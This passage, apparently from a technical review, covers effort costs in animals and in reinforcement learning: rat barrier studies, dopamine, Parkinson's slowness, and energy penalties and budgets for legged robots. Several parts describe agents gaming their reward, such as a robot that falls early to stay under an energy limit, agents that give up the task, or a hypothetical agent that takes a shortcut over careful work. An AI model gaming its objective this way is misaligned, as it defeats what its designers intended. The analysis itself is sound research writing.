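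The larger drink contained about 1,000 joules more than the smaller one. Lifting a 400-gram rat by 35.6 centimeters takes about 1.4 joules of mechanical work. Muscles waste much of the energy they use, but even if the climb used 10 joules, a rat that refused it to save energy would be giving up about 100 joules of food for each joule it saved, whereas the 2016 reaching formula values a joule of effort the same as a joule of food. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, also think the energy rodents use to climb such barriers is probably negligible, and that a barrier must impose some other cost as well.

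The rats leave most of the available food behind to avoid a small effort, though they still want it and can reach it. This is a clear case of neglect, but someone who recorded only their movements might call them economical.

Holec and colleagues' videos show that in the first ten trials after surgery, the rats with damage turned toward the larger reward 71% of the time but climbed the wall only 7% of the time. The sham group turned toward it 89% of the time and climbed 83% of the time. Some of the damaged rats put their paws on the mesh and then backed away. The damaged rats seem to have made the same plan as the sham group and abandoned it at the wall. They started going straight to the smaller drink only after repeated trials.

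A single penalty for effort doesn't fully describe these rats' choices. In another maze, rats with the same damage kept pressing a lever weighted with 20% of their body weight to get the larger reward, about as often as the sham group did, so the damage had not made all effort more aversive. Putting equal walls in both arms also didn't entirely close the gap between the groups, which Holec and colleagues attribute to a habit of choosing the smaller reward.

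A rat's willingness to climb a barrier for a larger reward can even depend on which way it has to turn. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats*, Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014) damaged the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, on one side of the brain. These rats chose the larger reward on about 30% of trials, but on more than 85% after five days with equal barriers. They avoided the climb most strongly when it was on the side opposite the damage. Depleting dopamine on one side of the brain did not have this effect. In *The mesocortical dopamine projection to anterior cingulate cortex plays no role*, Walton, Croxson and colleagues depleted dopamine within the anterior cingulate itself, and the rats' choices did not change either.

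Healthy animals also give up a larger reward if they are tired enough. Iodice, Ferrante and colleagues (2017), in *Fatigue modulates dopamine availability and promotes flexible choice reversals during decision making*, had eight mice run on a treadmill for 40 minutes before each test. The mice could then climb a 10-centimeter barrier for 0.1 milliliters of condensed milk or take 0.03 milliliters without climbing. Running at 40% or 60% of their maximum workload did not significantly change their choices. At 80%, they switched to the smaller reward on the first trial of the day. They switched back when the workload returned to 60%. They also switched back when both rewards were behind a barrier, even though they were still exhausted.

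A gradual rise in fatigue produced a sudden change in behavior, just as the agent with four plans jumps from careful work to the shortcut when λ passes 1. The immediate switch also suggests that the mice took their fatigue into account before choosing and didn't have to learn that the climb had become harder. The smaller reward may well be the sensible choice for a tired mouse, but the rats with brain damage were not tired, and they gave up food for little benefit by making the same choice.

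### Whether dopamine encodes effort

Salamone and colleagues argue that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens regulates how much effort an animal will exert, separately from how much it values food. Part of their evidence comes from rats that can either press a lever for food they like or eat ordinary chow without pressing. Drugs that block dopamine make the rats press less and eat more chow. Feeding the rats beforehand reduces both pressing and chow eating, so loss of appetite doesn't explain the drugs' effect. Drugs that boost dopamine tend to shift animals toward the option that takes more effort.

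Walton and Bouret accept that animals need dopamine to exert themselves for larger rewards, but deny that brief bursts of dopamine represent the effort ahead. In one experiment they review, monkeys saw a cue that announced the size of a reward and the effort needed to get it. The reward affected the activity of 47% of the dopamine neurons, and the effort affected only 13%. The monkeys in that study may have cared less about effort than reward, but dopamine neurons also responded more to reward in a second study, where the two had equally strong effects on the monkeys' willingness to work.

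Measurements of dopamine release in rats gave a similar result. The standard option was 16 lever presses for one pellet. When a cue offered four pellets for the same 16 presses, dopamine rose markedly. When a cue offered one pellet for only 2 presses, the rise was weaker, and it disappeared with long training even though the rats still preferred the easier option. In a related experiment, the larger reward required so much work that the rats came to prefer the smaller one, but the cue for the larger reward still released more dopamine.

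The barrier experiments can't settle this dispute, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose an animal's score for an option is

w × reward − λ × effort

where w is the weight it gives to reward. As with the speed of a reach, halving w has the same effect as doubling λ. Suppose a climb takes one unit of effort and earns two extra pellets. An animal with w = 1 and λ = 1.5 climbs. It stops climbing if λ doubles to 3, and it also stops if w falls to 0.5. In both cases it still prefers four pellets to two when there is no barrier. So an animal that gives up after losing dopamine may be overcharging itself for effort, or rewards may have lost some of their power to get it moving. The recordings favor the second explanation.

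Iodice and colleagues found more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice that had run hard than in mice that had barely run, although the tired mice were less willing to climb. Miller and colleagues had speculated that such a rise might explain why animals gamble after exertion, since drugs that raise dopamine often increase risk-taking in rats and people. At the time, nobody had tested the idea directly.

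### Slow movement in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes people move slowly. One explanation is that patients give too much weight to the energy a movement takes. *Moving, fast and slow* (Herz and Brown, 2023) examines the case for this view, which rests largely on an experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues with seven medicated patients. The patients reached for targets at various distances and had to keep their speed within a set range until they had completed 20 valid reaches of each kind.

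All seven patients were able to move at the required speeds, but they needed more attempts than healthy people, especially for fast reaches to nearby targets, which require the most acceleration and energy. They were no less accurate, which suggests that they weren't slowing down to avoid missing. Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the patients could use the energy but were less inclined to. Stories of patients who can barely walk but run from a burning house seem to support this, though Herz and Brown say such episodes are rare.

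But very slow movements save no energy. In the 2016 formula, a higher λ slows a worthwhile reach only to the speed that uses the least energy, and anything slower uses more. People with Parkinson's disease also use more energy than healthy people when they walk, and stiff muscles that work against each other waste more energy. Patients are also slow to relax their grip, which prolongs the effort.

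A weaker response to reward doesn't explain the slowness well either. Le Bouc and colleagues, whose study Herz and Brown discuss, asked people to squeeze a handle for money. Patients off their medication were less willing to squeeze hard for larger sums than medicated patients or healthy people. But in a model fitted to the results, reduced sensitivity to reward was associated with apathy, while slowness was associated with weaker muscle activation at every level of reward.

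Herz and Brown suggest instead that patients have trouble switching between holding still and moving. They argue that the switch itself could count as a kind of effort, and that patients who weigh this effort too heavily would be slow to start and stop a movement. This would also explain why they are slow to let go of a handle, even though letting go sooner would save energy.

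## Simulated controllers and a four-legged robot charged for their actions

Biologists have to infer λ from an animal's behavior, but researchers who train a simulated agent set it themselves, so they can train the same agent with and without an effort cost and compare the results. Agents trained without one tend to push as hard as their motors allow, and a little algebra shows why.

### Why free actions lead to full force

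Suppose an agent controls one motor with a command a between −1 and 1, where 1 means full force forward and −1 means full force backward. Each unit of force brings a benefit b, including any later effects. With no effort cost, the agent chooses a to maximize b·a. Each additional unit of force changes this total by the same amount, so the best command is 1 if b is positive and −1 if b is negative. Engineers call this use of only the extreme commands bang-bang control. If b is exactly zero, all commands are equally good.

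With a squared action penalty, the agent maximizes

b·a − λa²

A little extra force now adds to the penalty at a rate of 2λ|a| per unit, which is almost zero when the motor is barely pushing but grows as it pushes harder. The agent increases the force until the extra penalty equals the extra benefit. The best command is therefore b/(2λ), or full force if that exceeds the motor's limits.

An absolute penalty, λ|a|, subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of force. The benefit of each unit is also constant, at |b|, so the agent does nothing when |b| is below λ and uses full force when |b| is above λ. The table gives the best command for three values of b, with λ = 1.

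| Benefit b | No penalty | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A squared penalty makes the agent use less force over a wide range of benefits, but the agent still applies some force whenever there is anything to gain. An absolute penalty makes it ignore small benefits and doesn't change how it pursues large ones. When b is 3, the agent uses full force under either penalty, as it would without one. In Half Cheetah, where λ is 0.1 and the penalty is squared, a motor reaches full force once b reaches 0.2.

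Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) used standard control theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* to show that the same reasoning applies at every instant of a longer movement. Their argument requires that the motion respond in proportion to the force and that the reward, apart from any penalty, depend only on the body's position and speed. The benefit b then changes as the body moves, and the best command jumps from one extreme to the other when b changes sign. Similarly, a driver who has to reach a spot and stop there in the least possible time accelerates as hard as possible and then brakes as hard as possible.

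### What action penalties changed in simulation

Seyde and colleagues also tested how much worse learning programs perform when they can use only full force. Such programs usually draw each command at random from a bell curve, which allows any force between the two limits. The researchers replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss between full force in one direction and full force in the other. They tested four learning algorithms this way on simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs and running on four. On most tasks, the restricted programs did about as well as the unrestricted ones.

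The unrestricted agents had mostly settled on the extremes anyway, especially on the walking and running tasks. An exception was the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, which penalizes force. There the agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced.

To isolate the effect of penalties, the researchers trained two kinds of agent to swing up a pendulum, one restricted to full force and one unrestricted, with and without a squared penalty on their actions. Without the penalty, both succeeded, and the restricted agent did so faster. With the penalty, the unrestricted agent scored higher, because the restricted one could only apply full force and so kept incurring the penalty even after the pendulum was upright.

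They then added penalties to the two-legged walker and the four-legged runner. One penalty grew with the square of each command, and the other with the difference between consecutive commands. Together, the penalties made the commands smaller and smoother.

The penalties did much less for robustness. Agents trained with them coped only slightly better with noisy, delayed or frozen sensor readings, and the four-legged runner did worse on its original task. The gain in robustness may have been small because jerky commands did little harm in these simulations. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a body's own dynamics smooth out sudden changes in force. Simulated motors also never wear out, whereas constant switching between extremes can damage a real robot's hardware.

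When reward was rare, penalties sometimes led the unrestricted agents to give up on the task altogether.

### A robot that pays for energy

Horses and sheep walk at low speeds, trot at medium speeds and gallop at high ones, and biologists had long argued that each gait uses the least energy in its own range. Roboticists had usually programmed gaits by hand, but Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used an effort cost to explain them in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They trained a four-legged robot to move at a target speed and penalized it for using energy, without telling it how to order its steps.

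The robot was Unitree's A1, which weighs about 12 kilograms and has twelve motors. Apart from two small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, its reward at each step was

20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04P

Here v is the robot's forward speed, v* is the target speed, and P is the total mechanical power of the motors, calculated from their torques and speeds. The first term is a survival bonus, which the robot received until it fell or tilted too far. The second penalizes any difference from the target speed. The third is the effort cost, with λ = 0.04.

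The researchers trained a separate controller for each of three target speeds, using the same λ for all three. Each took about a day to train in simulation, on slightly uneven ground. A different gait appeared at each speed.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Energy per meter, trained controller (J) | Energy per meter, comparison controller (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
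| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal feet together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce, all four feet nearly together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The trained controller used 65% less energy than the comparison controller when walking and 47% less when trotting, but only 3% less when bouncing. At the highest target speed it was slightly slower, at 1.44 meters per second against 1.48, so the two were practically equal there. These figures come from simulation, and they somewhat overstate the trained controller's advantage because the comparison controller followed a fixed order of footfalls and moved its legs through the air along preset paths, which nobody had optimized for energy.

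The gaits carried over to the real robot without further training. To compare the robot with animals, Fu and colleagues used the Froude number, which is speed squared divided by the product of gravity and hip height. Animals of different sizes but similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's three gaits had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, and sheep change gait at about 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10.

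Without the energy term, the robot learned to take rapid, tapping steps at every speed. In one case, it fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. According to Fu and colleagues, such fast joint movements can burn out real motors. The energy term also reduced several quantities that designers often penalize separately, including torque, foot slip and abrupt changes in command, even though the reward included none of them.

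Other penalties can also produce a natural gait. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, had already trained a larger quadruped, ANYmal, with a penalty on abrupt changes in command. It too learned to trot without instructions about footfalls. On the real robot, their controller used an average of 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 97 for the best existing controller on the same sequence of speeds. Fu and colleagues added evidence that a single energy penalty can lead to different gaits at different speeds.

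The price was quite low for such a large effect. Below the target speed, the survival bonus and the speed penalty add up to 20v. If the robot uses e joules per meter, its power is e·v, and the reward simplifies to

v × (20 − 0.04e)

The energy penalty removes about 1.6 of every 20 units of reward from the trot, or 8%. For walking, it would have removed 3.5 of every 20 units with the comparison controller's gait, and it removed 1.2 with the trained controller's. Both gaits reach nearly the same speed, so even this small difference is enough to favor the one with the smaller penalty. The penalty changed how the robot moved but gave it little reason to move less.

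### Flat ground and standing still

The energy term worked only on uneven ground. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on perfectly flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Lifting a foot higher takes energy and brings no reward on flat ground, so the robot probably had no reason to learn it. Small bumps made low steps risky, and the robot learned to lift its feet without a separate reward. On flat ground, the energy penalty led the robot to neglect something the designers wanted but the terrain didn't require.

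Even on uneven ground, the robot first learned to stand still, around the 500th of 15,000 training rounds. It began to move forward only after that, using slightly more energy.

The reward formula makes standing still attractive to a robot that has not yet learned to walk. A motionless robot loses 20v* for missing the target speed, gets 20v* back as its survival bonus, and uses no mechanical power, so it scores zero. A robot that thrashes without getting anywhere scores below zero, because the formula subtracts a penalty for the energy it uses. Standing still therefore scores higher than thrashing, though walking would score far higher than either.

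Without the survival bonus, every term left in the reward would be a penalty, so the robot would score best by falling over at once and ending the run.

According to the simplified formula, the robot gets more reward for moving forward than for standing still whenever it uses less than 500 joules per meter. That is about twelve times what the finished trot uses, so even a clumsy gait is better than standing still. If the energy penalty were ten times larger (λ = 0.4), the limit would be 50 joules per meter. The finished trot would still be worthwhile, but the clumsy gaits of early training would not, and the robot might never practice enough to discover the trot. Fu and colleagues also kept a minimum amount of randomness in the robot's commands throughout training, which probably helped it start moving again.

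### Raising the price during training

An energy penalty that suits a skilled robot can be too high for a beginner, so many designers now start the penalty at or near zero and raise it during training. When λ is zero, any forward movement earns more than standing still. The robot first learns to walk inefficiently, and by the time the penalty is large, it has a gait it can make more efficient.

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a schedule for its energy penalty, which rises linearly from zero over the first 12,000 rounds of training and then stays constant. The robot is a Unitree Go2, a quadruped from the same maker as the A1, and it learns on stairs, slopes and rough ground. The paper uses the penalty only to choose among ways of moving that already work, and it sets limits on quantities such as torque and joint speed instead of penalizing them.

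Other designers tie the penalties to the robot's progress. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) increase the penalties as a humanoid robot's practice runs get longer. A run ends early when the robot falls, so longer runs mean it is learning to stay up. Seo and colleagues report that this schedule makes exploration considerably easier for the robot. They needed fewer than ten reward terms, where designers had often used more than twenty, and trained the humanoid in 15 minutes on one graphics card.

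*Shape Your Body* (2026) trains controllers for up to 50 different robots. It multiplies 19 penalties, including ones on torque, power and abrupt changes in command, by a single number that rises from 0 toward 1 during training. If the penalties outweigh the reward for moving, the software sets the sum of the reward and penalties to zero, so a struggling robot can't improve its score by falling over early. But once the sum is zero, the robot can use more energy without lowering its score.

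*GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a quadruped to put its feet on chosen spots. Some researchers phase in effort penalties, but here the penalties on energy and on abrupt changes in command had fixed weights. The penalty for stepping in the wrong place did start at zero and grow as the robot improved.

Fixed penalties are usually small. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) lists the reward terms for seven widely used legged robots. All seven are penalized for abrupt changes in command, and most are also penalized for squared torque. ANYmal can earn up to 1 unit of reward for matching the commanded speed and loses 0.00001 units per squared newton-meter of torque. If all twelve of its motors exert 20 newton-meters at once, the penalty is only 0.048, which gives a robot that is learning to walk little reason to stop trying.

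One recent method does the opposite, applying an extra penalty early and then removing it. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a simulated humanoid begins training under tilted gravity, which helps it forward as a downhill slope would. The penalty applies to the energy its motors put into the movement but not the energy they absorb. It discourages the robot from using its motors for work that gravity could do, and it disappears along with the tilt. Penalizing effort at the start is less of a problem in this setup because gravity helps even an untrained robot move forward with little effort.

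### What the robot gains and gives up

Kordos and colleagues trained twelve controllers with the energy penalty and twelve without it, keeping everything else the same. They measured efficiency by the cost of transport, which is energy divided by the robot's weight and the distance it covers. In simulation, the penalty lowered the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28. It also made the robot trot instead of bounding with frequent leaps.

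Robots trained with a penalty for energy use did worse on difficult terrain during training. The terrain got harder as a robot improved, and they reached an average difficulty level of 3.11, compared with 3.72 for robots trained without the penalty. On a real Go2, however, the controller trained with the penalty did better. It completed the hardest course, which had a 10-centimeter platform, a 20-centimeter platform and a ramp down, in four of five attempts, while a controller trained without the penalty failed all five.

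The difference probably comes from the gaits. The bounding robot spent about a quarter of its time with no foot on the ground, which left it more vulnerable to timing errors, while the trotting robot always had at least one foot down. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay to the simulated controls, the bounding robot's error in following the commanded speed nearly tripled, from 0.17 to 0.47 meters per second, while the trotting robot's error rose only from 0.19 to 0.26.

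This is a much larger gain in robustness than Seyde and colleagues found, but it depends on which gait uses the least energy. The A1 was also penalized for energy use at 1.5 meters per second, where it spent about half of each stride in the air.

The Go2 trotted at every speed, so it did not reproduce the change of gaits that Fu and colleagues had found. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because their penalty isn't divided by the distance traveled, but Fu and colleagues didn't divide theirs by distance either. A more likely explanation is that the Go2 had one controller for all speeds. When Fu and colleagues tried to train a single controller for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot. They got all three gaits into one controller by first having it imitate the three they had trained separately.

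Penalizing energy use also makes information more valuable. The Go2 normally had a map of the ground around it, which let it lift its feet about 2.3 centimeters on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. When the researchers removed the map but kept the penalty, the robot barely walked and held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles. A robot that can't see where high steps are necessary must either waste energy lifting its feet high everywhere or risk tripping.

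If a penalty is too high, the harm may not show up on easy ground. In *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025), a quadruped starts with movements learned on flat terrain, and a second controller adds corrections for harder terrain. The researchers penalized the squared size of these corrections, using six weights from 0 to 100. All six controllers did well on nearly flat ground, but those with weights above 10 did worse on high steps and steep slopes, where the robot needed large corrections. With weights below 0.001, the robot succeeded on difficult terrain, but its gait became irregular even on flat ground.

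The right penalty weight can also depend on the learning algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) strengthened the penalties on a simulated humanoid and got a smoother gait with its own algorithm. With the same reward, PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, learned slowly and ended up with a slow walk.

Finding a good weight therefore takes trial and error, which AI systems have begun to do. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran many rounds of experiments on a four-legged robot's reward. Raising the weight of the penalties on unstable movement to as much as 10 helped the robot follow its commanded speed, but a weight of 12 ruined its performance. A penalty on torque either made the robot perform worse or didn't help.

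## A humanoid robot with an energy budget instead of a penalty

Designers who adjust a penalty by trial and error often know roughly how much energy they want the robot to use. A budget lets them set that amount directly in training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an energy budget in *ECO* to train BRUCE, a 70-centimeter, 4.8-kilogram humanoid robot, to walk at 0.1 meters per second.

The training software searched for the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected energy use was at most 60 joules per practice run. A run lasted up to 24 seconds, so the limit works out to an average of 2.5 watts over a full-length run. The reward covered the usual goals, such as matching the commanded speed and staying upright. A second limit, on the difference between left and right, discouraged lopsided gaits.

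### A price that adjusts itself

Learning programs are built to raise a score, so ECO turns the limit back into a price. The robot's score is

reward − λ × (energy − 60)

Engineers call this λ a Lagrange multiplier. It starts at zero, and after each round of training the software changes it according to the rule

new λ = λ + β × (energy − 60)

except that λ can never fall below zero. The step size β is 0.001. (The paper prints the rule with the opposite sign, evidently a slip, since its text describes the multiplier rising when the robot exceeds the limit.) The table shows how four rounds might go. The 100 joules in the first round is about what BRUCE used before anyone set a limit, and the later energy figures are invented.

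| Round | λ | Energy used (J) | Over or under the limit (J) | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | +40 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 80 | +20 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 65 | +5 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 55 | −5 | 0.060 |

Within any one round, the robot faces the same tradeoff as under a fixed energy penalty, because subtracting a constant 60 doesn't change which gait scores best. Between rounds, however, the multiplier keeps changing until the robot's energy use settles at the limit. ECO also rescales the steps automatically, so its multiplier doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly.

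The designer still has to choose β. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the system break the limit, and one that reacts too strongly makes it overly cautious. In practice, a fairly wide range of values seems to work. BRUCE's energy use settled near 60 joules with β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Ramirez and colleagues tested a program that sorts data into two classes and had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as step sizes like β. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, but none of the penalties did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

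Adjusting λ to meet a budget can also fail in a way that a strict limit would not. When careful work earned only 8.5, the agent with four plans switched directly from the sweeping plan (8 units of effort) to the shortcut (1 unit) as λ passed about 0.43. Under a budget of 4 units, λ rises whenever that agent chooses the sweeping plan and falls whenever it takes the shortcut, so the agent keeps switching between the two. It never does the careful work, although that takes only 3 units. If it carries out the sweeping plan three times in every seven, its effort averages exactly 4 units, even though it uses twice the budget almost half the time.

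ECO's limit also applies only to the average. This is enough for saving battery power, but a designer with a firm requirement would want every run to meet it. Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain update never converges when applied to a smooth problem of this shape. A damped version, which responds to the current excess as well as the accumulated one, found the right answer.

### Nine fixed prices

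For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained BRUCE with an ordinary penalty on the same measure of energy. They tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 and averaged the results over ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. None of the weights gave a satisfactory result. Low weights saved little energy, and high weights made the robot unstable, so it often fell.

Some of the multiplier's advantage may come from its timing. It starts at zero and rises only when the robot exceeds its energy budget, much like the schedules that Kordos and colleagues, among others, use to phase in a penalty. The fixed penalties applied from the first round, when the robot could not yet walk. The comparison doesn't include a penalty that rises on a preset schedule, so it can't separate the benefit of an energy limit from the benefit of phasing in the penalty.

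The researchers also tried three other ways to enforce the two limits. The first, IPO, adds a penalty that gets steeper as the robot approaches a limit. At a low setting, the robot still exceeded its energy limit. At a setting ten times higher, it met the limit but its practice runs became shorter, which the researchers attribute to overly conservative behavior. The robot was conservative only in the sense that it acted less. The paper measures stability by run length, so this robot was at greater risk of falling. The second method, P3O, met both limits but took longer to train. The third, CRPO, also met both, but its training was unstable.

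Huang and colleagues compared ECO on the real robot with the fixed-penalty controller and with a model-based one, which plans the robot's steps from equations for its motion. They report that ECO used about 2.3 times less energy than the fixed-penalty controller and about 6 times less than the model-based one, based on total energy in single runs. Over ten runs at about 0.12 meters per second, the three controllers averaged 1.7, 3.9 and 9.1 watts, giving ratios of 2.2 and 5.2. The ratios were smaller in simulation, at roughly 1.4 and 3.

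Under the energy limit, BRUCE walked with straighter knees, stepped more lightly and bobbed less. In simulated tests with pushes from eight directions, it withstood about as much force as the fixed-penalty controller and more than the model-based one. A moderate limit therefore saved a lot of energy without making the robot easier to knock over.

### Finding a limit the robot can meet

An energy budget requires searching for a suitable limit instead of a suitable penalty weight. Huang and colleagues knew that the fixed-penalty controller used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They chose 60 joules, the lowest of these limits at which the robot's runs lasted about as long as with that controller after 1,500 rounds of training. A finer search showed that the robot could also walk stably with a limit of 50 joules.

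Setting the budget still takes trial and error, but a designer who knows that the robot now uses 100 joules can tell in advance that a budget of 60 is ambitious and one of 5 is absurd.

If the limit is too tight, λ keeps rising. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that the system can't meet the limit. The robot then behaves as it would under a very high fixed penalty. Falling can even help it stay within a limit on total energy, because a run that ends early uses no more. A gait that needs 100 joules for the full 24 seconds stays below 60 joules if the robot falls within the first 14 seconds. A low energy total therefore means little unless the robot also stayed up.

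Adding more limits made BRUCE's runs much shorter. Researchers had trained four-legged robots with many limits at once, so Huang and colleagues added three more for BRUCE: on collisions between its own body parts, on how fast its feet moved when they touched the ground, and on how high it lifted them. None of the methods they tested kept the collisions within the limit. When they removed the extra limits, the runs became longer again. Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid has less room to satisfy many limits together because it balances on a much smaller area than a four-legged robot.

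### What counts as energy

A joint's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its speed. It is positive when the motor pushes in the direction the joint is moving, which puts energy into the body. It is negative when the motor resists the movement, as a knee does when it lowers the body gently. Designers disagree about how to treat negative power. The next table gives the values of four common measures for a joint that exerts 10 newton-meters while pushing or braking at 2 radians per second, or while holding still.

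| Activity | Signed power | Absolute power | Positive power only | Absolute torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 20 W | 20 W | 20 W | 10 N·m |
| Braking | −20 W | 20 W | 0 W | 10 N·m |
| Holding still | 0 W | 0 W | 0 W | 10 N·m |

A penalty on signed power gives the robot credit for braking. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) uses such a penalty, along with a separate one on squared torque. According to *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026), the motors of current four-legged robots typically waste the energy from braking instead of returning it to the battery, so counting only positive power comes closer to what they draw.

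ECO counts absolute power, so braking counts against BRUCE's energy budget as much as pushing does. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, the September 2026 paper on training under tilted gravity, argues against this measure because a humanoid needs braking to keep its torso stable. A penalty on absolute power discourages this braking as much as it discourages wasteful pushing. The paper's own early penalty covers only positive power. At 1 meter per second, the finished controller put 13.3% less energy into each meter of walking than a controller trained in the ordinary way, while the energy absorbed by braking hardly changed.

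The objection is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. The tilted-gravity study didn't try an absolute penalty of the same size, and it kept a very small one in the reward throughout. BRUCE resisted pushes as well under an energy limit as under a fixed energy penalty, but both counted braking as energy use.

Penalizing positive power alone also caused problems. The tilted-gravity method normally rewards robots for moving forward within a certain range of speeds. When the researchers removed that reward and kept the penalty, some robots pushed themselves along on one leg, far from the commanded speed, and others walked but used much more energy.

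All three measures of power leave out the effort of holding still. A motor that supports a bent knee draws current even though nothing moves, so *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) penalizes absolute torque instead. *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments* (Arm, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) penalizes positive power plus the heat produced in the motor windings, which grows with the square of torque. With this penalty, the paper's 15.65-kilogram robot, a candidate design for exploring the Moon, walked on 23.4 watts, 23% less than with the usual penalties on torque and abrupt movement.

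Even this careful measure leaves out most of the energy the robot uses. Its electronics draw 77 watts while it stands still, so the saving is only about 6.5% of the total. As with human reaching, it matters whether one counts the energy used at rest. A robot would have a reason to finish sooner only if that energy counted against it.

### When saving energy costs reliability

BRUCE fell when the weight on energy was high, but it was still learning to walk, so it may have fallen because it had not learned how. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026) penalized energy use only after their robot had learned to climb. The robot, DoubleBee, balances on two wheels and has two tilting propellers that help it over steps. The researchers first trained it with no energy penalty, then continued training from that same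 controller with five different weights on energy and tested the results on simulated 6-centimeter steps.

| Weight on energy | Energy per one-step climb (J) | Runs that cleared a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 658 | 39.8% |
| 8 | 505 | 11.8% |

At a weight of 8, a successful climb took 32% less energy than at 0, but the robot succeeded less than a quarter as often. Li and colleagues compared energy only among runs that climbed exactly one step, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient. They trained each version once, so small differences may be chance, but the drop in success at a weight of 8 is too large to dismiss as chance.

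At a step, the propellers both lift the wheels and keep the robot upright, which probably explains why the penalty did so much damage. Lifting the wheels over a 6-centimeter edge takes about 14.6 newtons of thrust, a little under half the robot's weight. Staying upright also takes thrust, because wheels pressed against a step can't roll back under a leaning body. The researchers estimate that about 10 newtons is enough to push the robot back toward vertical. An energy penalty applies equally to wasted thrust and to thrust that keeps the robot from toppling.

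A failed climb can also use more energy than a successful one. The physical DoubleBee used an average of 823 joules when it climbed two steps, but 1,788 in a run where its body jammed against a step. A robot that uses too little thrust to save energy may not save any if it then gets stuck.

Saving energy and staying safe don't always conflict. BRUCE was about as hard to push over with its energy limit as without it, and the Go2 became more reliable when a penalty led it to trot. The conflict seems to arise once the obvious waste is gone and the remaining energy is used for something useful, such as braking a fall or holding the body up. People seem to face the same conflict when they walk downhill.

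The effort penalty at which a robot becomes too conservative also depends on the task. Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog with the same penalty for walking and for running. At 0.1, the dog walked well but crawled when it was supposed to run. Energy budgets also need to be adjusted for the task. Huang and colleagues raised BRUCE's limit to 70 joules for walking at 0.15 meters per second and 80 joules for 0.2, and they suggest relaxing it when the robot is about to climb stairs.

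### Energy the robot has no reason to save

An energy limit doesn't affect a robot that is already below it. Suppose BRUCE's best gait so far used 90 joules and the limit were 100. The multiplier would stay at zero, and the robot would train as if there were no limit. If another gait earned slightly more reward and used 99 joules, the robot would switch to it.

After training, BRUCE used about 2.2 watts in the simulator where it had learned, below its limit of 2.5 watts. This is probably because training included random variation in its commands and frequent pushes, which took extra energy to correct. The objective did not reward the robot for using less energy than the limit allowed.

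Some designers therefore do the reverse, setting a requirement on the reward and minimizing energy. As Peri and colleagues describe it, the method of Mahankali and colleagues trains one controller for the task alone and another for the task and energy together, and penalizes the second whenever it does worse at the task than the first. Peri and colleagues get a similar effect with a single controller. At each training step, they find the small change to the controller that would save energy and remove any part of it that would alter the reward. In simulation, this cut energy use, measured as torque, by an average of 64% with about the same performance.

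Putting the task first suits a robot dog that is supposed to run, but it would not have restrained the agent with four plans. If that agent has to match the highest reward available, which is 11, only the sweeping plan qualifies, however much effort it takes. If a reward of 9 is enough, the agent does the careful work, which takes 3 units of effort instead of the sweeping plan's 8. But if the sweeping plan took only 2 units, the agent would choose it to minimize effort.

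## Simulated agents that stop exploring, break things or look less

A robot learning to walk earns reward for forward speed, so even a clumsy gait earns some. In many other tasks, an agent earns nothing until it succeeds. If mistakes reduce its reward, it can learn to avoid them long before it learns how much reward success brings.

### A small charge that ended the search

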